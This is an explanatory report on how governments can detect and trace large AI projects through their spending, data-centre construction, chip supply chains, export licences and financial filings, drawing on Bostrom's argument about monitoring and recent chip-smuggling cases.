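# How Governments Detect and Respond to Large AI Projects Acquiring Chips and Capital

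## What a frontier AI project must acquire, and who can see it

A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or a state to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. It needs specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity, money and skilled people. By 2026 the leading projects were acquiring so much of each that many outsiders, from chip vendors to county planning officers, kept some record of it. Governments have reason to read those records because advanced AI affects military power and economic competition, and a state that learns late of a lead, whether a rival's or a domestic company's, has fewer ways to respond. How much a government can learn, and how early, depends on the evidence each purchase leaves.

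### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. During *training*, computers process huge amounts of text and other material and gradually adjust the parameters to improve the outputs. Running the finished model for users is called *inference*, and each answer requires more computation. The same chips can often do both jobs, so outside observers may not be able to tell from the chips alone whether a project is training a model or running one.

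*Compute* means the computing work that goes into training and running AI systems, or the capacity to do that work. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers. A total in FLOP measures a training run; a rate in FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the machinery. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose a developer links 100,000 of them into a *cluster*, a group of chips connected so that they can work on one job, and runs it for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of its maximum speed. The training run then comes to

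100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Ten thousand chips would reach the same total in 900 days, so the size of a run alone does not determine the size of the cluster used.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert stocks of them into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude because it considers only peak speed, and Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses.

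### The scale in 2026

The largest known AI data centre by power is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it and built it for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Epoch AI puts the capacity of its computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts (MW), about enough to power a city the size of San Diego. The largest by compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, where SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch's data, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* dates to 18 November 2026, cover 96 AI data centres with a total of 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring their full capacity to 19.6 GW. New York City's peak demand is 11 GW.

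Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pay for much of this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year came to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Some of that spending is on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

AI developers raise money on a similar scale. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares added $26 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The previous record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion privately in March. In November it closed the first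 $11 billion of a further round after giving up on an initial target of $30 billion or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

### Bostrom's argument about monitoring

Twelve years earlier, when no AI project spent nearly this much, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether governments would notice a project that was close to building *superintelligence*, an intellect that far exceeds humans in practically every field. He discusses this on pages 84 to 86 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His reasoning is roughly as follows.

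1. Superintelligence would have extreme security implications. A government would therefore be likely to nationalise any project on its own territory that it thought close to success.
2. To do so, the government must see the project coming. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence imminent.
3. If prestigious scientists came to share the belief that there was a substantial chance of its being near, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the groups and individuals at work on it.
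4. Keeping track of the leader is a limited task, and surveillance of the several best-resourced projects may be enough for it. Preventing all unauthorised work is much harder, because many small groups and individuals can make at least some progress.

He concludes that a state could promptly nationalise any project that began to show sufficient progress.

Bostrom stops well short of a prediction, qualifying his conclusion with "probably" and "could" and describing several ways that detection or response might fail. Some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, and he thinks this is truer of AI than of *whole brain emulation*, the copying of a scanned human brain into software, where he expects steadier intermediate successes. Bureaucracies can be clumsy, and officials may avoid a subject that has become disreputable. Even a correct warning may go unheeded. For example, Leó Szilárd had to persuade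 Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter before President Roosevelt would look into an atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained sceptical after the project had reached full scale. Bostrom does not rule out a total intelligence failure. Critics have attacked the first premise rather than the second. Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, thinks it is politically naive.

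The fourth premise depends on resources, and Bostrom's claim about the equipment AI research needs is now outdated. He says projects that require a lot of physical capital, such as whole brain emulation, would be easier to monitor, whereas AI research "requires only a personal computer" and some of the theory needs only pen and paper. On that view, a state would have to look for people. Bostrom thought this feasible because most capable researchers with a long-standing interest in the subject have published papers, spoken at conferences, posted on forums or taken degrees in leading departments, and their correspondence would lead to others. But a project that was secret from the start could pass for an ordinary software company. Only a skilled reading of its code would expose it, and no agency has the staff to read much code that closely.

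Cheap equipment also meant that the richest project might not be the most advanced. Bostrom allowed that one person or a small group could come up with the last critical idea, at least if the eventual system turned out to be simple. A system with many parts to tune would probably need a larger effort.

### How the growth of compute changed the premise

The compute used to train frontier models has since grown so fast that personal computers are irrelevant to building one. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites two of Epoch's estimates: growth of four to five times a year from 2010, in a May 2024 study, and about five times a year for leading language models since 2020. Even at the lower rate, the compute of a leading training run would grow about a millionfold in the ten years between Bostrom's book and that study. Developers increased compute most by using more chips per cluster,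 but they also ran chips for longer and bought faster ones.

Frontier AI projects also need large amounts of capital. In a dissent contributed to Katja Grace's online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the example of an AI team with a billion-dollar budget. He argued that such a team would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered unlikely. Anthropic incurred five times that budget, $5 billion, in computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Prothom Alo.

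So Bostrom's rule that physical capital makes a project easier to watch now applies to frontier AI, though he had not expected it to. The Manhattan Project is a better comparison than it was in 2014. Bostrom notes that it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, the vast majority of them construction workers or building operators, and a frontier AI project also depends on a great deal of non-scientific labour. This change strengthens the fourth premise most. If capability depends on compute, the best-resourced projects are also the most likely to lead. Compute also has few large owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

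This is less useful to a government that wants to stop all unauthorised work. People can still develop ideas on small machines, and falling compute requirements may bring old frontier capabilities within reach of modest clusters. One member of Grace's group, posting as Larks, concluded that if a state can find and take over the leading projects more easily than it can suppress the small ones, it has a reason to try to beat its competitors with its own team rather than ban the work.

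### What each input leaves behind

The inputs reach outsiders' records at different times. The intervals below are rough and apply to new capacity.

| Input | Trace it leaves | Who holds the record | How long before a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Share sales, loans, long-term contracts for compute | Investors, banks and auditors; a securities regulator if the company sells shares to the public | Often years |
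| Buildings and power | Permits, grid connections, construction visible from above | Local authorities, electricity companies, sellers of satellite images | Commonly a year or more |
| Chips | Orders, shipments, vendors' revenue, export licences | Chip makers, server assemblers, cloud companies, customs and export-control offices | Months |
| People | Papers, conference talks, degrees, changes of employer | Universities, publishers, employers, colleagues | Years, with no fixed link to any one model |

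The earliest record of a particular project is financial, though access to that record varies. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. BOL News' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company's public filings disclosed nearly $900 billion in long-term computing commitments. Much of that money will pay for capacity that does not exist yet. OpenAI, still a private company, declined to comment on its November funding round, and the public learned the terms from people who spoke anonymously.

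Construction comes next. In September 2026 builders were at work on a data centre in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, nearly five times the compute at Colossus 2. Anyone with access to satellite images could therefore see the construction more than two years before the site is projected to reach that capacity.

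Chips give less warning of a training run. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may only assemble servers. After the hardware reaches its final owner, installation can take weeks or months, and the training run comes after that.

None of these warning signs appear when a developer reuses a cluster it already has, because it can start another training run immediately without raising money, building a data center or ordering chips.

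### Existence, ownership, use and capability

A government may want to learn from these records whether a project exists, who owns it, what it is computing, or how capable its systems are. Strong evidence on one of these questions is often of little use for the others.

A project's existence is the easiest thing to establish, at least for a large site, but its buildings and power supply can still give a misleading picture of its compute. *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that analysts used aerial photographs and other available information to estimate that generating capacity at Colossus 2 would grow from 0.4 GW in January 2026 to 2.4 GW by the end of the year. The article adds that the photographs don't show whether the new buildings contain any racks of chips. Power is also an unreliable measure of compute. New Carlisle has about 10% more power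 than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less compute, because the two sites use different chips.

Knowing who legally owns AI chips may be of little use in identifying who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on and rent the rest from cloud companies. Oracle, for example, owns the chips for the New Mexico site, but OpenAI will use them. An investigator could trace those chips to Oracle through the chip maker's sales records, but would need the rental contract to trace them to OpenAI. Joint ventures and companies set up to hold a single data centre can also stand between the owner and the user. Location is no better a guide to who uses the chips, because American cloud companies often build abroad and Chinese companies can rent compute outside China.

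Knowing who uses a data centre does not show what they use it for. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* divides the uses into research, training and inference. A large fleet of chips may serve several purposes at once. Google, for example, divides its chips among Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, the systems that choose advertisements, and outside cloud customers. Heffernan puts inference at about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. If that is right, a data centre at full load is more likely being used to answer users' questions than to train the next model, and its power consumption alone would not show which.

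Capability is the hardest of these to infer from images or financial records. Compute sets a rough limit on what a developer can attempt, but the result also depends on data, the researchers' skill and *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how little compute a given capability requires. Two training runs of equal size can produce models of quite different ability, and a failed run consumes as much electricity as a successful one. Capability is equally weak evidence of the resources behind it. Anyone can test a released model, and the results may prove that a capable system exists, but they would not show which data centre trained it, who owned the chips, or whether the developer was already using something better internally.

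## Tracing AI chips from factory to owner

An AI chip passes through several companies on its way from design to a working cluster. Each keeps records for commercial reasons, such as billing the next company or honouring a warranty. A government with access to those records can learn how many chips exist and, with less certainty, who has them. The early steps are easier to follow because few firms perform them.

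| Step | Main firms | What their records contain | Who can compel them directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Orders to the factory, sales by customer | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, using ASML's machines | Wafers processed for each customer, share that work | Taiwan; the Netherlands for ASML |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold to each customer | South Korea, United States |
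| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips of each design | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn and others | Serial numbers, delivery addresses | United States, Taiwan |
| Distribution | Resellers | Buyer's name, declared end user | The reseller's home country |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, landlords of server space | Tenants, electricity, sometimes equipment | The host country and the operator's home country |
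| Use | Cloud customers | Accounts, payments, hours of computing | The same countries, through the cloud company |

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips own no factories. They send a design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and the foundry prints many copies of it onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations. A foundry needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible.

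TSMC's wafer records can be used to calculate the maximum number of chips it could have made. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². The H100's silicon measures 814 mm², so one wafer can yield at most 86 H100s, and fewer in practice because of the wafer's round edge and manufacturing defects. Ten thousand wafers can therefore yield at most 860,000 H100s. TSMC knows how many chips work because it tests them, but an outsider has to guess.

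Memory supply provides a separate check on how many AI chips are made. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data can move quickly between them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The common 80-gigabyte version of the H100 uses five stacks, so a million stacks are enough for at most 200,000 chips. To understate its production, a chip designer would have to get TSMC and its memory suppliers to understate theirs by matching amounts.

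Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC dominates CoWoS, the packaging method used for frontier AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Packaging is therefore the last point at which one company handles nearly all of the chips, and the best place to count finished ones.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands can demand records from their own companies. The United States has a less direct route, the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a product can fall under US law even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States, as long as it was made using American design software or equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers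 US export controls, extended those controls to certain high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. American officials have no right to search a Taiwanese factory, but they can threaten its access to the American technology it depends on.

A foundry knows how many chips it has made for a customer, though it may not know who that customer is working for. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules barred from using TSMC, and found silicon that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order matched the part. Three months later BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on how foundries and outside packaging companies should check their customers. US rules now presume that certain advanced chips are data-centre chips, and therefore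 controlled, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers with ties to China and some other countries.

Huawei also has processors made inside China. Those chips do not appear in TSMC's accounts, and foreign governments cannot compel the Chinese factories to disclose their output, so those governments have to rely on estimates.

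### From server to user

After packaging, assemblers mount the chips on boards, usually eight to a server, and ship the servers to cloud companies or resellers. Large buyers such as Microsoft buy from the chip designer or a major assembler, so their purchases are fairly easy to trace. A small buyer may purchase through one or more resellers, each of which knows only its own customer and whatever that customer has declared about the final destination.

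The owner may then install its servers in someone else's building, an arrangement called colocation, so one company holds the electricity contract and another holds the chips. An analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia said that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users" of the computing capacity. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

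One company dominates chip packaging, but after the chips leave the factory, records of them could be held by a large and changing group of resellers, landlords and tenants in many countries. A government with a good count of chips at the factory may still know little about who owns them a year later, and even less about who is using them.

### Working out how many chips could be hidden

An analyst can put the factory count and the ownership records into one sum. Let P be the number of AI chips produced, T the number traced to a named owner, and L the number of untraced chips that have failed or gone to scrap. Then

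hidden chips ≤ P − T − L.

L covers only untraced chips, because T already includes any broken chip in a known company's warehouse. An analyst who does not know L can set it to zero, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, which leaves 4.5 million, or 22%, untraced. That is the upper bound on untraced chips that still work. If 5% of them had failed, the bound would fall to about 4.3 million.

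Chips can be unattributed without being hidden. Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million of the remainder to China without tracing them to particular companies. Another 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and owners it could not identify. The remainder can include a university's 500 chips, if nobody has published the purchases, or a server waiting in an assembler's warehouse. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which they consider enough to leave room for hidden facilities.

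The result is also sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large estimates. If the production figure were 5% too low, correcting it would add a million chips to the bound, raising it from 4.5 million to 5.5 million. An error in T matters just as much. If a company bought 50,000 chips and quietly resold them, an investigator who relied on its invoices would still count them as traced, so the true number of hidden chips could exceed the calculated bound.

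A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, would contain only 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips. To rule out a covert cluster of that size by accounting alone, an analyst would have to account for more than 99.5% of world production. If the public figures are roughly right, they are enough to rule out a secret project with 6 million chips, but not one with 100,000.

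Epoch AI works mostly from public information. A government could learn more by requiring Nvidia to hand over its customer list and then asking those customers what they did with the chips. It would still know more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of data centres covers sites with about 15% of the chips, or some 3 million, though it includes only large sites that it can confirm from public sources.

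New chips are easier to bring under control than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, and they judge it technically sufficient today. If someone broke the rules, governments could halt production at the few factories concerned. But the system would need an inventory of existing chips when it started. Chips sold earlier could stay outside it for as long as they worked, and the search for them would depend on incomplete records like those behind the 4.5 million figure. Their assessment also excludes legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty, any of which could prevent states from setting up the system.

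### Export licences as a source of information

Export controls are meant to stop certain sales, but they also produce records. An exporter that needs a licence has to tell the government what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what purpose. If it does not need a licence, officials may have only a customs declaration, which contains much less information about the eventual user. A government therefore learns more when it requires licences for more transactions.

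For a few months the United States seemed about to regulate nearly all exports of advanced AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small purchases. It measured purchases in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for small purchases as 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

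BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the country-by-country accounts that the rule would have produced were never created. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but would keep its existing controls on sales to China and most of the Middle East.

In January 2026 BIS set conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. The official text on govinfo requires the exporter to certify that the United States has enough supply, that production for China will not use foundry capacity needed for American customers, and that the recipient has shown adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance. The test gives officials a check on the chips before export, but it cannot show what the buyer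 does with them afterwards.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can use advanced AI chips without importing them by renting time on chips in other countries. In the early and middle 2020s, US law barred these companies from buying the most advanced chips but did not clearly bar them from renting access abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Data from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Nikkei Asia, cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). If these projections are right, even a perfect count of the chips inside China would omit a large part of the compute that Chinese developers use.

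BIS responded with an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies from certain countries. The Vanguard USA (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. Companies from Macau are also covered, and so are foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. In H100s, the threshold is

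12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

TechCrunch's conversion, which The Vanguard USA reports, is about 750. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for 90 days, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1% of the 3 × 10^26 in the earlier example. The threshold therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier project. An operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings, because it also applies to linked data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) defines these as separate sites connected to operate as one pool.

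The duty to investigate customers may be the most valuable part for a government trying to trace users. The supplier must obtain information about the data centre's own checks, including whether companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) interprets the rule as raising a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. Holland & Knight's lawyers read the rule more strictly and say BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. They add that the duty extends to a customer from an unlisted country that is training models for, say, a Chinese company.

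The obligations continue after delivery, so a data centre needs permission if it later starts renting controlled chips to a covered company above the threshold. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about the middle of February 2027. In principle, their applications will give BIS a list of data centres abroad that provide substantial compute to Chinese companies. But an operator that wants to hide such a customer has a reason not to apply, so the list will probably be less complete for the companies that BIS is most concerned about.

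The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. According to The National Law Review, each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to count American companies' chips in the five countries without reviewing licence applications. The reports need not include serial numbers, so an inspector who found a chip in the wrong place could not trace it to a shipment from the report alone.

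It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. BIS had earlier advised that US export rules did not apply to a company providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the customer. The new rule creates a large exception to that advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. BIS maintains that a 2023 rule on chips supplied "for an entity" in China already covered some of these arrangements. It advises companies that broke that rule to come forward voluntarily, which would give it information about past as well as current rentals.

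Even if the rule survives, it is of little use for monitoring American or allied projects. Its reporting duties depend on a customer's nationality or a shipment's destination, so they do not apply to a project that uses American chips in an American data centre.

### How investigators have found diverted chips

Court cases show how people evade these controls. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. According to the indictment, they bought the chips through a Florida company and shipped them through Malaysia and Thailand with false paperwork. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which contained ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips.

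In a Texas case involving much larger sums, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. The defendants had falsified shipping documents, and investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to China. In a related scheme, workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand.

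An anonymous tip started an investigation in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with deceiving server suppliers about the final user. The servers, which officials valued at about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia.

The useful evidence in these cases was payments, shipping papers and a tip. A worldwide inventory could hardly have exposed any of the cases, because 400 chips are 0.002% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. The exporters also named plausible buyers to their suppliers, so the chips may well have looked properly traced in a vendor's records.

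Megaspeed International, a cloud provider in Singapore with subsidiaries elsewhere in South-East Asia, operated openly. US authorities began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) reports that US and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time.

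The case later reached Nvidia's leadership. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman suspected of spying for China. The Justice Department had not reached a conclusion about the suspicion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), and Beijing called it baseless. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the US Treasury secretary had meanwhile questioned the oversight of Nvidia's customers and that the company had set up a committee on export controls. A government that traces chips through the seller's records depends on how carefully the seller vets its customers.

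That same week BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them any goods covered by US export rules and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed says it obeys US rules. Alibaba, which owns one of the listed companies, calls that listing a mistake and denies that the company ever diverted controlled chips.

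Much of the difficulty in tracing chips is identifying the companies involved. Malaysian company filings identify Megaspeed as the parent of Speedmatrix, a listed firm in Malaysia. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre owned by a third company, YTL. BIS also listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but the Malaysian government replied that its records showed no such company operating or renting a data centre there. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) explains that PT Megaspeed International is an Indonesian subsidiary.

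### Checking where a chip is

An owner's claim about a chip's location is hard to verify without a visit, so engineers have proposed estimating the location from how quickly the chip replies to a message. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result, while the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 km. For a landmark in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

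The owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it appear closer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the key is nearby, but it is good evidence of the chip's location only if nobody can extract the key and put it in another machine. A slow reply proves very little because a congested network could also cause it. A chip that never replies may be in a smuggler's warehouse or switched off. Confirming a chip's location also does not identify the customer renting it.

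Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that could help data-centre operators check where their chips are. An optional tool is most useful to owners who want to find their own equipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips sent abroad and would require exporters to report signs of diversion. It had not become law by 12 November 2026, when the chairmen of three House committees asked for it to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. Proposals for international agreements go further, and seven of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations.

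A host country can also ask companies which chips have come through its ports. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to follow additional rules when they export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that a law would also require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. He said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A single declaration at import would not reveal these re-exports.

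The disclosure duty will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, so it will not cover Chinese-made chips. The government does not expect to put its data-centre bill before Parliament until 2027. The Jakarta Post reported that in late November the ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China.

Electricity figures may help officials identify a data centre that has imported far more chips than it could be running, but the figures cannot show how many chips are there. To count them, officials would need to compare the equipment in the building with the import records. Johari has not said whether operators will have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone will inspect the sites.

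## Tracing the money: fund-raising, company filings and investment screening

Financial records can be the earliest sign of a new project, but they are patchy. Governments collect most of them to protect investors, preserve competition or control foreign ownership, and what officials learn about an AI project depends on how its owner chose to pay for it.

### What each source of funds reveals

In a private share sale, the investors learn the most. They can ask for accounts, forecasts and contracts before they commit, though they normally have to keep this information confidential. The US government may receive only a Form D, a short notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company must file one within 15 days of the first sale if it relies on Regulation D, a common exemption from the duty to register shares. The company must list its directors and senior officers, the amount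 on offer, the amount sold and the number of investors, but it does not have to say what it will buy. For example, Elon Musk's xAI disclosed in December 2023 that it had sold about $135 million of a planned $1 billion in shares, but the filing did not show how many chips it planned to buy. Companies that use a different exemption do not have to file the form.

Listed companies report their capital spending every quarter, but the figure covers the whole company and rarely shows how much went to one site or one model. Alphabet pays for Google DeepMind out of Google's profits, so DeepMind's costs are included in a much larger total and it never has to raise money from outside investors. A private parent company may publish nothing. The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew with funding from a private parent.

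A public offering reveals far more, because the company must publish audited accounts and describe its main contracts and risks. It can first send the SEC a confidential draft, which lets officials see the accounts before the public does. But officials could easily mistake the commitments in such a filing for current spending, and so greatly overestimate the compute the company has today. Anthropic's computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, for example, would take 45 years to work through at its third-quarter rate of $5 billion, so it evidently expects to spend much more per year than it does now. Cash already spent is a better measure of resources, though a developer can spend billions on a training run that fails.

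Borrowing often goes through a project company, which exists only to own a single site. In October 2025 Beignet Investor LLC issued about $27 billion of bonds for Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the joint venture behind the site. Meta kept 20% and agreed to rent the buildings. Meta announced the arrangement itself, so its link to Beignet was public. A tenant that wanted to stay hidden could use much the same structure. The bonds, the building permit and the electricity contract might then carry only the name of a company with no staff, registered at a lawyer's address.

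American officials have no complete register of company owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Even a complete register could miss the tenant of a data center, who controls the chips through a lease and may own no part of the project company. Publicly listed tenants must disclose their large leases, but they usually report one total rather than a figure for each site.

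Suppliers sometimes finance their own customers, and a supplier's filings can then reveal a private developer's plans. In October 2025 the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price. OpenAI would earn the warrants in stages as it deployed up to 6 GW of AMD's chips. As a listed company, AMD had to report the main terms to the SEC within four business days, while OpenAI, which is private, did not.

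Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a state, publish as much as their governments choose. The country receiving the money may learn more, because its screening officials look for investments by foreign states.

### Securities filings, merger notices and foreign investment

The table gives the main instruments as they stood in late 2026. A deal can trigger several of them or none.

| Instrument | Trigger | What officials receive, and when | Power to stop the deal |
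|---|---|---|---|
| Form D (US) | Private share sale under Regulation D | Amounts offered and sold, names of officers; within 15 days of the first sale | None |
| Registration and periodic reports (US) | Public offering or listing | Accounts, main contracts and risks; before the offering, then every quarter | The SEC can hold up an offering over poor disclosure, but not over national security |
| Merger notice (US) | Purchase of voting shares or assets above a threshold adjusted each year ($126.4 million in 2025) | Deal documents and business information, in confidence; usually 30 days before completion | Competition agencies can sue |
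| CFIUS (US) | Foreign control of a US business, or certain minority stakes in a sensitive one | The buyer's owners, the terms, the target's technology; before completion if filing is compulsory | The president can block or unwind |
| National Security and Investment Act (UK) | A stake passing 25%, 50% or 75% in a company in a listed field, including AI | Similar information; before completion | Ministers can block or unwind |
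| EU screening | Set by each member state | The member state's file, parts of which it shares with the European Commission and other members | Member states only |
| Security review (China) | Foreign control of a company in a sensitive field | A filing before the investment | The reviewers can block or unwind |
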